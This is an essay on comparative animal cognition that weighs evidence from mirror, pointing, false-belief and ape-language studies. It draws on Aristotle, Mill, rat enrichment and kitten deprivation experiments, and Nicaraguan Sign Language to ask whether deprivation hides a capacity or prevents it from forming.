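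The elephant case is less clear-cut. In the mirror test, an experimenter puts a mark on an animal's head where the animal can see it only in a mirror. If the animal looks in the mirror and touches the mark, it seems to recognise itself. Daniel Povinelli reported in 1989 that two Asian elephants failed, although they could use the mirror to find hidden food. Joshua Plotnik, Frans de Waal and Diana Reiss objected that the mirrors in such studies were too small for an elephant and out of reach of its trunk. Their paper *Self-recognition in an Asian elephant* (2006) describes a test with a mirror about 2.5 metres square inside an enclosure at the Bronx Zoo, where three elephants could smell it, touch it and look behind it. One of them, Happy, repeatedly touched a white cross on her head but not an invisible mark on the other side.

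Happy's success is evidence that elephants can recognise themselves, but it doesn't prove that the bigger mirror made the difference. If one elephant in three passes even with a good mirror, two elephants chosen at random would both fail about 44% of the time. The other two elephants at the Bronx Zoo may also have recognised themselves but not cared about the mark, since elephants often cover themselves in mud and dust.

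Dogs do poorly on one test of *object permanence*, the ability to keep track of things that are out of sight. The experimenter puts a reward in a small container, carries the container behind a screen or into a box, leaves the reward there and shows the dog that the container is empty. In *Bringing comparative cognition approaches to AI systems*, Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz explain that later researchers found the container distracted dogs, who tracked it instead of the reward.

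The container could also make dogs look better than they were. Emma Collier-Baker and colleagues reported in 2004 that dogs chose the right box only when the empty container ended up next to it. Passes in that test were no more trustworthy than failures, so a better test had to do without the container. Holly Miller and colleagues (2009) hid food in one of two containers at the ends of a beam and then rotated the beam. Dogs failed after a half turn, which put each container where the other had been. They succeeded after a quarter turn, unless the experimenters had stopped them from seeing which way the beam went. They also succeeded when the beam stayed still and someone led them halfway round it. So dogs can follow hidden food, but they are easily misled when another container stands where the food used to be.

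### What chimpanzees know about seeing

Chimpanzees beg from people by holding out a hand. In *What Young Chimpanzees Know About Seeing* (1996), Povinelli and Timothy Eddy used this habit to test whether six young chimpanzees understood that a person must see a gesture to answer it. Each chimpanzee could beg from either of two experimenters, only one of whom could see. They did well when one person faced them and the other had her back turned. But they begged about equally from a person with a bucket over her head and a person with a bucket on her shoulder, and improved only with practice.

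Kaminski, Call and Tomasello (2008), in *Chimpanzees know what others know, but not what they believe*, describe how researchers came to doubt the begging tests. Almost all the laboratory tests that chimpanzees had failed required them to communicate cooperatively with a human, while many of the promising anecdotes from the wild involved competing with other animals. A low-ranking chimpanzee has a strong reason to care whether a dominant one can see the food it wants.

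Hare, Call and colleagues (2000), in *Chimpanzees know what conspecifics do and do not see*, made a dominant and a subordinate chimpanzee compete for two pieces of food. (A conspecific is a member of the same species.) The dominant got almost all the food it could see and easily reach. But the subordinate often got food when it had the better view, for example when a barrier hid one piece from the dominant.

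The subordinate might have watched where the dominant went and taken the other piece, without thinking about what anyone could see. To rule this out, Hare and colleagues gave the subordinate a small head start in some trials, so that it had to choose before the dominant came in. It still preferred the food that only it could see. *Do chimpanzees know what conspecifics know?* (Hare, Call and Tomasello, 2001) describes a test in which the subordinate could see both the food and the dominant. The subordinate approached more readily if the dominant hadn't watched someone hide the food.

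Like the chimpanzees, capuchin monkeys at first preferred the hidden food in the competition test. But they lost the preference when they had a head start, which suggests that they had been reacting to the dominant's movements. This failure, reported in *Do capuchin monkeys know what conspecifics do and do not see* (Hare, 2002), deserves some weight because the monkeys had the same kind of rival and the same reason to choose well as the chimpanzees. Their success without the head start also shows that they understood how to get the food.

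The new test added competition, but as in Leon's second interview, other things changed too. A chimpanzee replaced the human, and the subject could take food instead of asking for it. Competition may therefore not have been what the chimpanzees lacked in the begging test. Later researchers found that chimpanzees take account of a person's eyes when they communicate with humans, so they can show what they know about seeing without a rival present.

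### Nine comparisons of apes and children

Povinelli and Eddy also gave their begging task to children, who did better than the chimpanzees. *The mismeasure of ape social cognition* (Leavens, Bard and Hopkins, 2017) criticises nine studies for claiming that humans have some social ability that apes lack, and this study is the earliest of them. The chimpanzees had to point at a person through a hole in a plexiglass barrier. The experimenters couldn't teach the children to do that, so the children chose by placing their hands on a handprint. The children may have done better because they understood more about seeing or because their response was easier.

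In all nine studies, conditions for the apes and the children differed in four ways. Only the apes were in cages. The children had grown up with people who point at things and hand them over, which few of the apes had. The researchers mostly recruited children by advertising to parents, but took whatever apes a zoo or sanctuary had. The test procedures also differed. In eight of the nine studies, the ages of the two groups didn't overlap. One study compared one-year-olds with apes aged 6 to 31.

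In the University of Portsmouth's *Environment, more than evolution, might underlie human-ape differences in social cognition*, Bard compares this to growing sunflowers by a sunny window and tomatoes in a dark corner, then concluding that sunflowers grow faster. The analogy describes the design fairly, but we already know that plants need light. Researchers have to find out whether a cage or a difference in age affects these tests.

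There is independent evidence that some of these differences affect performance. Dogs perform worse when they have to work through a physical barrier, so a cage might hold apes back too. As evidence that experience matters, Leavens and colleagues cite a study in which children were better than apes at using a pointing gesture to find hidden objects. Two of the apes, an orangutan called Chantek and a chimpanzee called Erika, had grown up among people and scored about as well as the children, but averaging their scores with those of the other apes had hidden this. Whether such an upbringing creates an ability or reveals one is a separate question. Two apes are too few to settle how much experience matters, but their scores are a good reason not to attribute the whole gap to evolution.

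Leavens and colleagues add a much more sweeping argument. They say that nobody can measure a mental state such as a belief or a wish to share information, so nobody can test whether one caused a behaviour. They compare inferring the mental state from the behaviour to finding Sue wet and concluding that it has rained. But Sue being wet is evidence of rain, though not proof. The argument also works against their own purposes, since it would rule out behavioural evidence that apes and children are mentally alike. Their case against the nine studies doesn't depend on it.

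### Six metres and two metres

The clearest of the nine cases concerns pointing. *Differences in the Nonverbal Requests of Great Apes and Human Infants* (van der Goot, Tomasello and Liszkowski, 2014) examined what infants and apes are doing when they point to ask for something. The gesture might be left over from reaching, or it might be an attempt to direct another person's attention, expecting them to work out the rest from what both know about the situation, which psychologists call *common ground*. Someone who is reaching should first get as close as possible to the object, while someone who is directing attention can point from across the room.

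Twelve-month-old infants sat beside an adult and dropped balls or walnuts into a toy. When these ran out, the infants could see more in a mesh cage 0.95 or 1.8 metres away, with a second adult behind it. For the apes, one keeper handed out pieces of banana at one end of a row of connected cages, and another stood 6 metres away with a bucket of bananas. The infants could crawl to the mesh and the apes could walk to it, but neither could reach the objects or food behind it.

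About half of the infants who responded pointed from where they were, while every ape that asked for food walked over to it first. The researchers concluded that only the infants were relying on common ground.

In *Distal communication by chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes)*, Leavens, Reamer and colleagues (2015) investigated the same question with 166 chimpanzees. *Apes Point from a Distance* (Leavens, 2015), a summary of that work, explains that each chimpanzee had four trials, with food 1.0 to 1.5 metres away, to match the infants. The researchers counted a gesture only if the chimpanzee also looked back and forth between the food and the person. This time, about half the chimpanzees signalled from a distance.

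| Group | Distance to the item | Signalled only from a distance | Moved close to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 infants | 0.95 and 1.8 m | 9 (1 more did both) | 7 |
| 12 apes | 6 m | 0 | 10 |
| 166 chimpanzees | 1.0 to 1.5 m | about half | about half |

(Three infants and two apes in the first study did neither.)

In the first study, van der Goot and colleagues placed the apes' food at 6 metres, the longest distance the enclosure allowed, because a longer walk should tempt an ape to stay put and point. Leavens and colleagues call this placement inexplicable, overlooking the stated reason. It was a reasonable guess, since the infants in the study had pointed more than they crawled at the longer of their distances. But 6 metres is more than three times that distance, and an ape might doubt that a keeper so far away would notice its hand or know what it meant. The researchers could have checked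 this by also testing the apes at 1 or 2 metres, but they didn't.

Distance wasn't the only difference. The researchers had invited only infants whose parents said they could already point, and the adult beside each infant offered encouragement such as "This is fun! Let's continue!". The experiment with 166 chimpanzees differed from both earlier ones in other ways too, as Leavens and colleagues acknowledge, so it doesn't prove that the extra distance caused the apes' behaviour. It does disprove the claim that apes never point from a distance.

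The new test doesn't by itself show that chimpanzees understand common ground. Leavens argues that if pointing from a distance is a sign of that understanding, chimpanzees have it too, and if it isn't, the infants' pointing didn't show that they had it. He prefers the second option, which would leave us knowing less about infants than we thought.

### The reply from Leipzig

Michael Tomasello and Josep Call, who ran many of these comparisons at a Max Planck institute in Leipzig, have answered this sort of criticism several times. In *Assessing the Validity of Ape-Human Comparisons* (2008), they reply to the field researcher Christophe Boesch that control conditions deal with most of the mismatches. They add that there is no evidence that captive apes have fewer cognitive skills than wild ones, and that apes raised by humans may have more. That last point also supports their critics, because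 it implies that an ape's experience affects what it can do in a test.

Critics complain, for example, that a human tests the apes, so only the children face a member of their own species. Tomasello (2018), in *Great Apes and Human Development*, gives a good reply based on control conditions. With the same experimenter and procedure, the same apes pass when they have to tell whether someone knows where food is, but fail when they have to tell whether someone has a false belief about it. If the human tester were the obstacle, they should fail both tasks. The false-belief task may still make some further demand, however.

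In *Thirty years of great ape gestures*, Tomasello and Call (2018) still think that apes and humans communicate for different reasons. Human infants often point at things just to share their interest in them, which is called *declarative* pointing. Apes' gestures are almost all requests. Three young chimpanzees raised by humans never pointed declaratively, even at surprising events that would make an infant point. In the two systematic studies of apes that had learned signs or symbols, requests made up 96% to 98% of what they produced. Apes also don't seem to mime what they want. In *Differences in the Ability of Apes and Children to Instruct Others*, Grosse, Call and colleagues (2015) taught apes and young children to work two devices, then gave only a human adult access to them. Children often acted out what the adult should do, but the only ape that did so was a chimpanzee raised by humans.

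Infants and apes also differed in a newer version of the pointing test. In *Prelinguistic human infants and great apes show different communicative strategies*, Gretscher, Tempelmann and colleagues (2017) found that 20-month-old infants often moved in front of the experimenter and pointed to a distant reward. The apes tended either to stay where he could see them and point towards him, or to go out of his sight and point towards the reward.

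Critics such as Leavens and colleagues cite exceptions, including Gua, a chimpanzee raised in a family home, who pointed to her nose when asked where it was, and several bonobos who pointed to inform people of things. They also object, fairly, that sceptics apply a double standard when they demand unequivocal proof of an ape's motives, which nobody could give for a one-year-old child either. But answering a familiar question about one's nose is different from calling someone's attention to a passing aeroplane, and a few exceptions are compatible with a large difference in how often apes and humans point things out.

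Part of the dispute is about which capacity is being tested. Requests for food are a better test of whether apes can direct a person's attention to something, because an ape with no interest in sharing could have that ability and not show it otherwise. But Tomasello and Call are asking whether apes want to share their interest as infants do, and giving apes a different motive, such as getting a banana, can't test for that.

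Some of the claimed differences have narrowed. One of the nine studies reported that infants, but not chimpanzees, ask for something that is no longer there by pointing to its usual place. Lyn, Russell and colleagues (2013), in *Apes Communicate about Absent and Displaced Objects*, disputed this, and Tomasello and Call now accept that apes will point to an empty plate to ask for the food that used to be on it. They also say that apes have surprising trouble following a human's pointing. The title of a more recent study, *Chimpanzees follow human pointing when attention is engaged*, suggests that some tests may not have engaged the chimpanzees' attention. The study also gives a reason not to accept every success. In an earlier experiment, 43% of 138 chimpanzees passed a test of this kind, but the experimenter's finger was right next to the correct container and may simply have drawn them to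 it.

### Do apes understand false beliefs?

For a long time, false belief was the best example of a limit on apes' understanding. To pass a false-belief test, a subject has to expect someone to act on a mistake, for instance by looking for food where it used to be. Chimpanzees passed tests of whether they knew what others had seen but kept failing false-belief tests, and Tomasello and Call concluded that apes understand what others want and perceive, but not that others can be wrong.

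They changed their view somewhat after an experiment in which the apes only had to watch. Christopher Krupenye, Fumihiro Kano and colleagues, in *Great apes anticipate that other individuals will act according to false beliefs* (2016), showed films to chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans and tracked their eyes. In one film, a man sees someone in an ape costume hide in one of two haystacks. While the man is away, the costumed figure leaves altogether. The man comes back with a stick to hit the figure. Both haystacks are now empty, so an ape that was only searching for the figure would have no reason to look at one more than the other.

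Of the 30 apes that looked at a haystack as the man approached, 20 looked first at the one where he wrongly believed the intruder was. In a second film, about a stolen stone and two boxes, 17 of 22 looked first at the box where the man would expect the stone. If the apes had looked at random, a split as uneven as the first would happen about one time in ten, and a split as uneven as the second about one time in sixty. The first result is weak by itself, but the two together are fairly persuasive.

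In 2019, Kano, Krupenye and colleagues tried to rule out the possibility that the apes had only learned a rule, such as that people look for things where they last saw them. Some apes learned at close range that a new kind of barrier was opaque, while others learned that one which looked the same from afar was see-through. All of them then watched an actor stand behind the barrier while someone moved an object. Only the apes that had found the barrier opaque expected the actor to be mistaken. Both groups saw the same behaviour, so a rule about behaviour alone would not explain why their expectations differed.

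The false-belief studies show the limits of the argument from control conditions. The apes' success in the knowledge tests had ruled out fear of the tester and lack of interest in the food. But false-belief tests usually also require the ape to choose based on someone else's mistaken belief when it knows the truth, which an ape watching a film does not have to do.

Measuring belief this way may also leave out part of what researchers wanted to test. Tomasello notes that in many studies apes still don't base their decisions on what others believe, though he cites a 2017 exception in which apes had to help a person. An ape could expect the man to go to the wrong haystack and still be unable to use that expectation when choosing between two boxes. The results of similar experiments with human infants have also been hard to replicate, which is a reason for some caution about the method.

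### Nim and Kanzi

Both sides accept that humans and chimpanzees differ in speech. Several chimpanzees raised in human homes heard about as much speech as a child does, but none learned to talk. Leavens and colleagues call this a true species difference. But an ape that can't control its voice might still be able to learn a language, so from the 1960s onwards researchers taught apes to use gestures or printed symbols.

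Herbert Terrace began one such project in New York in 1973 with a chimpanzee he named Nim Chimpsky. Nim learned about 125 signs from American Sign Language, and his teachers recorded more than 19,000 combinations of them. Terrace at first thought Nim was making simple sentences. He changed his mind when he studied the videotapes, as he and his colleagues explained in *Can an Ape Create a Sentence?* (1979). Nim's utterances continued to average about one and a half signs, while a child's grow longer as the child learns more words. His longest utterance, of sixteen signs, mostly repeated "give", "orange", "me" and "eat". About 40% of his utterances copied signs his teacher had just made, compared with less than 20% for young children.

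Other researchers objected to the conditions. Nim had dozens of teachers, who drilled him in a small, bare classroom and often withheld things until he signed for them. Years later, Chris O'Sullivan and Carey Page Yeager compared how he signed in drills like these and in relaxed conversation. In conversation he interrupted less and signed spontaneously more often. Like Leon, Nim did better when he was relaxed, but Leon produced complicated sentences, whereas Nim still showed no sign of grammar. Although the classroom had made him look more like a mimic than he was, it probably hadn't hidden a language.

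Kanzi, a bonobo, seemed to do much better. He picked up his first symbols as an infant while researchers were trying to teach them to his adoptive mother, and he learned to follow spoken English. Sue Savage-Rumbaugh and colleagues (1993) gave him 660 spoken requests, many of them too odd to carry out from habit, such as putting one unlikely object in another. For most of the test he couldn't see the speaker, to guard against the kind of cueing that had misled people about Clever Hans. Kanzi, who was eight, carried out 72% correctly, and Alia, a two-year-old girl, carried out 66%.

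The linguist Robert Truswell later looked more closely at the errors. On requests to fetch two things, such as "the oil and the tomato", Kanzi got only about 22% right, while Alia got 68%. He often brought just one. Truswell takes this as a sign that Kanzi didn't group words into phrases the way human grammar does, and relied mostly on the words and their order to work out what people wanted. Kanzi might also have had trouble remembering two objects at once. His many successes with other requests make it unlikely that he was bored, frightened or confused about what to do, so this failure is more informative than Nim's silence in a classroom could be.

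In 2025, Luke Townrow and Krupenye reported on a game in which a person tried to find a treat under one of several cups and then gave it to the bonobo. Kanzi and two other bonobos pointed to the right cup more often, and sooner, when the person hadn't seen where the treat was. Chimpanzees had failed this kind of cooperative task with a human in the 1990s. The bonobos were pointing to get food, though, so the result doesn't contradict Tomasello and Call's claim about motives.

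In *Evidence for representation of pretend objects by Kanzi, a language-trained bonobo* (2026), Bastos and Krupenye gave Kanzi something like a child's tea party. An experimenter pretended to pour juice from an empty jug into two empty cups, pretended to tip one out, and asked Kanzi where the juice was. He pointed to the cup that was still "full" about two-thirds of the time, when guessing would have been right half the time. He did about as well with an imaginary grape. When he could choose between a cup of real juice and a cup of pretend juice, he took the real juice in nearly four-fifths of trials, so he probably didn't think the empty cups contained juice.

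The researchers think Kanzi kept track of juice he knew wasn't there. A less generous explanation is that he had learned to avoid any cup someone had just tipped, after seeing people empty thousands of real ones. The test with real juice doesn't rule this out. Kanzi, who died in 2025, had also lived among people and symbols since infancy, so we don't know how many other bonobos could do what he did. But he could answer spoken questions by pointing, so the experimenters could ask him something that would be very hard to ask most other apes.

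### Anthropofabulation

Researchers often judge whether an animal really has an ability by comparing its performance with what humans do. The philosopher Cameron Buckner argues that they frequently hold too flattering a view of humans when they do this. In *Morgan's Canon, Meet Hume's Dictum* (2013), he calls this mistake *anthropofabulation*, a blend of "anthropocentrism" and "confabulation", which means making up an explanation of one's own behaviour and sincerely believing it.

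People easily give mistaken reasons for their own choices. In an experiment by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and strongly favoured the pair on the far right, which they said was better made. If we believe such explanations, we will think that humans usually act on careful reasoning, and then deny that an animal has a capacity because its success depends on habits, cues or rules of thumb. Under Morgan's Canon, named after the psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan, researchers should not credit an animal with a higher mental process if a lower one would explain its behaviour. Buckner wants to balance this with David Hume's rule that when humans and animals behave alike, the same explanation should apply to both.

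One of the nine comparisons shows what can go wrong without Hume's rule. Povinelli and colleagues had an experimenter look above one of two cups instead of at it. They reasoned that anyone who understood what looking means would ignore the glance and choose at random. Three-year-olds chose at random, while chimpanzees followed the glance, which the researchers took as a sign that chimpanzees understand looking only superficially. But when other researchers gave the test to human adults, the adults responded like the chimpanzees, which by the same reasoning would mean that human adults also understand looking only superficially.

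Something similar happened in the pointing experiment. Seven of the twenty infants only crawled towards the toys, and three did nothing. Van der Goot and colleagues suggested that the infants who didn't point might have been intimidated or unmotivated, and that more would point in better conditions. They didn't make the same allowance for the apes. They had some reason not to, since ten of the apes were keen enough to walk over and ask for food, but an ape can be keen on food and still be unsure whether pointing from 6 metres will work.

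Researchers can avoid comparing animals with an idealised human by testing humans too, but the results don't always favour the animals. Terrace compared Nim with records of what real children said, including their short sentences, repetitions and mistakes. The children's sentences grew longer over the years, while Nim's did not.

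## Does deprivation hide a capacity or prevent it from forming?

Kanzi kept track of pretend juice, but he had lived among people and symbols since infancy. Suppose a bonobo from an ordinary zoo plays the same game and points at random. She may be able to keep track of pretend juice but not understand what the experimenter wants, so her capacity is hidden. She may lack the capacity but still be able to acquire it if she spent long enough with people who play such games. Or she may lack it and be too old to acquire it now, though she could have done so as an infant.

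An observer would see the same random pointing in all three cases. In the first, the bonobo has the capacity but lacks the conditions for showing it, so a better test would help her. In the second, she lacks the conditions for developing the capacity and needs an education. In the third, those conditions came too late or not at all, and supplying them now makes no difference.

### Aristotle's two kinds of potential

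Aristotle, in *On the Soul*, separates the first two cases by distinguishing three senses of "knower". Any human being is a knower in the weak sense, because humans are the kind of creature that can learn. Someone who has learned grammar is a knower in a stronger sense, because she can use her knowledge whenever she likes unless something external prevents her. Someone who is now recognising a letter A is a knower in the fullest sense. Bowin (2011) calls the change from being able to learn to having knowledge a "first transition", and the change from having knowledge to using it a "second transition".

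Aristotle thinks learning a skill and using it are different kinds of change. Learning alters the learner, usually through repeated instruction, but a builder isn't altered when he uses his skill to build a house. Whatever leads someone to use what they already know therefore "ought not to be called teaching but something else". Formation conditions bring about the learning, and display conditions bring about the use of what was learned. Aristotle also says we might call both a boy and a grown man potential generals, but in different senses.

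Neither sense quite fits an eighty-year-old man who could have become a general if someone had trained him when he was young. Humans can learn to command an army, but he no longer can. So a claim about potential may be true of a kind of creature but false of one of its members.

### Mill on the nature of women

In *The Subjection of Women* (1869), the English philosopher John Stuart Mill attacked the laws that put women under the authority of men. Defenders of these laws said women's nature suited them to their position. Mill replied that nobody knew what women's nature was.

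1. People have observed women only in societies where men had power over them.
2. Circumstances strongly affect what people become, and women's circumstances have differed greatly from men's.
3. We can call a difference between the sexes natural only if education and circumstances could not have produced it.
4. To work out which differences those are, we would need to know the laws by which circumstances form character, and nobody knows them.
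5. So nobody can know the natural differences between the sexes, as long as people have seen them only in their present relation.

Mill supports the second premise with examples of people who mistake the effects of a situation for a natural tendency. Some people thought the Irish were naturally idle because a tenant farmer deep in debt to his landlord didn't work hard. Mill also compares women's character to a tree kept half in a vapour bath and half in the snow. Some shoots grow luxuriantly, some are stunted, and some burn off and disappear. Men then suppose the tree grew into this shape by itself.

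Mill adds that women hide much of what they think and feel from the men who have authority over them, and that most of their capabilities have never "been called out", so even the women don't know them. His argument therefore allows for capacities that are hidden, undeveloped or perhaps permanently lost. He doesn't have to say which explains any particular difference between women and men.

Mill calls it presumptuous for anyone to decide what women can or can't be by nature. His argument doesn't imply that women and men are equal in every capacity, and he doesn't claim that they are. This makes his argument stronger, because an opponent can't refute it by pointing to real differences in what men and women have achieved. To claim that the sexes were naturally equal, Mill would have needed evidence about women's nature, which he had just argued the societies he knew couldn't provide.

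His practical proposal doesn't depend on women and men having equal natural abilities either. If women are naturally unable to do something, no law is needed to stop them, and the only way to find out what people can do is to let them try.

Later in *The Subjection of Women*, Mill says that "negative evidence is worth little", while positive evidence is conclusive. No woman had written anything comparable to Homer, which left it uncertain whether a woman could. But Elizabeth I had governed England, so a woman certainly could govern. A popular joke held that men really govern under queens. If so, Elizabeth's success was a false positive, like Clever Hans's. Mill answered that picking able ministers is a large part of a ruler's job, and that most great queens had kept overall control themselves. One such queen refutes the claim that no woman can govern, although her example doesn't show how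 many women could.

Mill's third premise sets a very high standard, since it is hard to show that circumstances could not have produced a difference. But he allows that some conjectures are more probable than others, and someone who says that a difference is entirely artificial has to meet a similar standard.

A more serious difficulty is that women faced fewer barriers in some fields than in others. Mill himself points out that no law stopped a woman from writing Shakespeare's plays, yet women had distinguished themselves more as rulers than in the arts apparently open to them. An opponent could reasonably count this as some evidence that women had less capacity for the arts, but it is weak evidence because a woman who could legally write plays still needed an education and an audience, and Mill thought that women writers depended on men's approval.

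### Rats in rich and bare cages

Mill could not compare women raised under different conditions, but researchers can compare rats that way. In *Effects of enriched and restricted early environments* (1958), R. M. Cooper and J. P. Zubek studied two strains that, unlike the rats Rosenthal gave his students, really did differ by breeding. One was good at learning mazes and the other was bad at it. Some rats grew up in cages full of objects to explore and others in restricted surroundings. Cooper and Zubek compared them with rats from normal laboratory cages, which housed groups but had little in them, and reported the following average numbers of errors.

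| Early environment | "Bright" strain | "Dull" strain | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enriched | 111.2 | 119.7 | 8.5 |
| Normal | 117.0 | 164.0 | 47.0 |
| Restricted | 169.7 | 169.5 | −0.2 |

Dull rats from enriched cages did almost as well as bright ones. Someone who saw only the rats from normal cages would have missed this and thought that the dull strain was bound to learn badly. The normal cage was nearly as bad for the dull strain as the restricted one, but nearly as good for the bright strain as the enriched one. So the same upbringing may be good enough for one group and deprive another.

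The bottom row also supports Mill's restraint. Someone who tested only the rats from restricted cages would conclude that the strains had the same potential, although they respond very differently to a normal cage. **Equal performance under deprivation is no better a guide to potential than unequal performance.**

The middle row is the least reliable, because its 11 rats of each strain came from an earlier experiment, and something else may have changed between the two experiments. The bright rats may also have gained more from the enriched cages than the table shows, if the maze was too easy to measure further improvement.

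"Dull" is a misleading word for such animals. *Tryon's Rat Experiment*, an overview on Gwern.net, describes the most famous attempt to breed rats for maze running and reports that the resulting difference was largely specific to mazes. In *Performance of "maze-bright" and "maze-dull" rats on an automated visual discrimination task*, Markowitz and Sorrells tested 25 descendants of those rats, and the "maze-dull" ones did better.

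Errors in a maze can't show whether a poor cage stopped a rat from becoming a good learner or only made it too frightened to show what it could learn. Studies of rats' brains suggest that deprivation at least partly prevents the capacity from forming. *Psychobiology of plasticity* (1996) reports that different experiences changed the thickness of rats' cortex and the branching of their nerve cells, and that enriched early experience improved learning on several tests. The brain changes were similar whether the rats entered the new surroundings at 25 days old or at 285, fully adult. So a grown rat from a poor cage might still catch up. A direct test would be to move adult dull rats into enriched cages and run them through the maze at intervals.

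### Kittens with one eye closed

Sometimes a capacity can form only for a limited time. In the 1960s, the neurophysiologists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel sewed one eyelid shut in kittens at about the age when kittens first open their eyes, and opened it two or three months later. When they covered the other eye, the kittens behaved as if they were blind, although the pupil of the deprived eye still reacted to light. Most cells in a normal cat's visual cortex respond to signals from either eye, but in these kittens hardly any responded to the eye that had been shut.

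The kittens recovered little of what they had lost, even after the eye had been open again for many months. Closing an adult cat's eye for months caused no such loss. Hubel and Wiesel found that kittens were most vulnerable at about four to eight weeks old, when even a few days of closure could do damage, and that they were largely safe after they were about three months old.

The kittens probably couldn't see with the affected eye, rather than being able to see but not showing it. They got around well using their other eye, so they weren't unwilling to move, or too ill or frightened to. The brain recordings also didn't depend on the kittens' behaviour.

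Aristotle believed that an animal acquires its senses before birth, so a newborn already has the power of sight and only needs something to look at. Hubel and Wiesel's findings partly support this. In very young kittens that had never seen anything, many cells already responded to both eyes. The deprived kittens had apparently lost connections they once had, like Mill's burnt shoots, rather than failed to form them, like someone who never had a lesson. Closing both eyes left many more cells responsive than closing one, which suggests that when only one eye was closed, the open eye took over some of its cells.

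Still, "it can no longer form" can mean only that nothing tried so far has worked. A new treatment could show that the capacity was still able to form.

### Words for thoughts in Nicaragua

Deaf children in Nicaragua created a new sign language when they came together in special schools, and it became richer as younger children learned it. Researchers group its users by when they first encountered it. In *Referential shift in Nicaraguan Sign Language*, for example, the first cohort started before 1986 and the second between 1986 and 1990. The older signers therefore grew up with an early, less developed form of the language.

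Pyers and Senghas (2009), in *Language Promotes False-Belief Understanding*, asked whether language helps people understand that others can have false beliefs, or whether this understanding would develop without it, only later. Over two years, they recorded the signs that adolescent and adult signers used for mental states such as thinking and knowing, and gave them a false-belief test that needed few words. Scientific American describes the test as a series of pictures about two boys and a toy. One boy leaves the room, and the other moves the toy. The signer then chooses a last picture, in which the first boy looks either where he left the toy or where it is now.

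Signers with less developed language were less likely to choose the picture in which the boy makes a mistake. Adults who had learned the early form of the language as children did badly on the test, despite many years of living among other people. But over the two years, those who gained words for mental states also got better at it. Their understanding had apparently not formed earlier but could still form in adulthood.

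Morgan and Kegl's *Nicaraguan Sign Language and Theory of Mind* summarises earlier studies in which deaf people who learned language late did worse on false-belief tests than both hearing people and deaf people who learned it early, so deafness itself doesn't seem to be the obstacle.

*The contributions of language and inhibitory control to false belief reasoning* gives evidence against the possibility that the signers already understood false beliefs and language only helped them to show it. Among deaf children with delayed language, vocabulary and a grasp of sentences like "she thought that the toy was in the box" predicted success even on tests that used as few words as possible. If language mattered only for following the instructions, it should have mattered much less on these tests.

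*Rethinking the Relationship between Social Experience and False-Belief Understanding* takes the opposite view, that social experience helps children use ideas about the mind that they already have. It predicts that experience should affect how even very young children do on tests where they only have to watch a scene. As predicted, 23-month-old deaf children of hearing parents failed such a test, while hearing children passed. But we would expect the same if early conversation helps the ideas to form, so this result doesn't decide between the two views.

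Studies of *homesigners*, deaf people who communicate with their own gestures because they have never learned a conventional language, provide better evidence. Gagne, Goico and colleagues (2018), in *False belief understanding requires language experience, but its precursor abilities do not*, tested adult homesigners over the age of 25. The homesigners could work out what another person sees, but showed little understanding of false beliefs. Their success on the first task makes it unlikely that they did poorly on the second simply because being tested confused them.

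The false-belief test may still have required more than an understanding of false beliefs. *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding* compared homesigners with first-cohort signers and with hearing Nicaraguans who had little schooling. Some people in both comparison groups also failed, although the hearing group had spoken Spanish all their lives. Perhaps they seldom talked about people's thoughts, or school may make people better at tests like this one.

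Using fewer words doesn't necessarily make a test easier. In *False belief understanding in deaf children*, Meristo, Surian and Strid (2024) found that children with cochlear implants, devices that give deaf people some hearing, did better than chance on a spoken false-belief test but not on two non-verbal ones. *Deafness, Hearing Loss and the Development of Mental State Reasoning Skills*, a review, describes a study of deaf young adults in which the age at which people had learned to sign didn't predict their scores on harder tests of this kind. The reviewers point out that those tests were probably in writing, which may have hidden a difference.

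Language probably helps an understanding of false beliefs to form. The Nicaraguan study can't show that the new words themselves caused it, because nobody assigned signers at random to learn them. Signers who picked up more words may also have spent more time with other people, and learned about false beliefs that way.

### Does human rearing create or reveal social understanding in apes?

Apes that grow up with people, called *enculturated* apes, often do better than other apes in tests of social skills. In the 1990s, Josep Call and Michael Tomasello thought a human upbringing might give apes a new kind of social understanding. They changed their minds in *The role of humans in the cognitive development of apes revisited* (2004).

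In *Can the chimpanzee mind be upgraded?*, Call (2006) points to experiments in which chimpanzees competed for food. Chimpanzees that humans hadn't raised knew what others could see, so human rearing can't be necessary for that knowledge. Call now thinks the abilities are "already there", though human rearing may enhance them.

He gives two similar cases. At first, only chimpanzees with language training solved analogies, but later researchers found that chimpanzees without it could match relations too. Other chimpanzees had to choose the smaller of two amounts of food to get the larger. They kept failing with real food but succeeded when numerals stood for the amounts, so the numerals seemed to have given them a new ability. Later, apes managed the task without numerals.

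Call also suggests that enculturated apes might do better in laboratory tests without understanding more, because they are less afraid of humans and pay them more attention. Dogs and domestic goats also do well when a person gestures to show where food is, which may require only looking in the same direction as the person.

Critics think Tomasello in particular has underestimated the effects of upbringing. Berio and Moore (2023), in *Great ape enculturation studies*, say that he accepted in 1999 that enculturated chimpanzees seem to learn to imitate, but went on to argue that humans evolved a special adaptation for imitation. Cecilia Heyes argues that children learn to imitate through their culture. Her view gains some support if apes can learn to imitate from a human upbringing, although humans could still have evolved to learn it more easily.

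Berio and Moore think human-reared apes are valuable because every child grows up in some culture, so nobody can compare children who have one with children who don't. Mill faced the same lack of a comparison group when he wrote about the sexes. Apes can grow up with or without human culture, but few have grown up with it. Many comparisons of apes and children are also mismatched, which makes the results harder to interpret.

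The two sides may be right about different abilities. Call has a strong case that rearing reveals, but does not create, what chimpanzees know about seeing. For imitation, he accepts that the evidence of an advantage for enculturated apes has grown, and says its basis remains unclear. But the critics haven't shown that ordinary apes are unable to imitate rather than uninterested in copying people.

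Living conditions also affect how apes solve practical problems. *Chimpanzees' (Pan troglodytes) problem-solving skills are influenced by housing facility* (Forss, Motes-Rodrigo and colleagues, 2020) compared chimpanzees at a Ugandan sanctuary, most of them rescued from illegal trade, with chimpanzees at a German zoo. In one task, a banana lay behind a small hole in a clear box, and the chimpanzee had to reach it through a larger hole further along. All but one of the 40 sanctuary chimpanzees got it, compared with 9 of the 19 at the zoo. In another task, 38% of the sanctuary chimpanzees and none of the zoo chimpanzees used a piece of rope to get honey out of a curved channel. But the zoo chimpanzees were better at learning which colour of lid hid food (100% against 77%).

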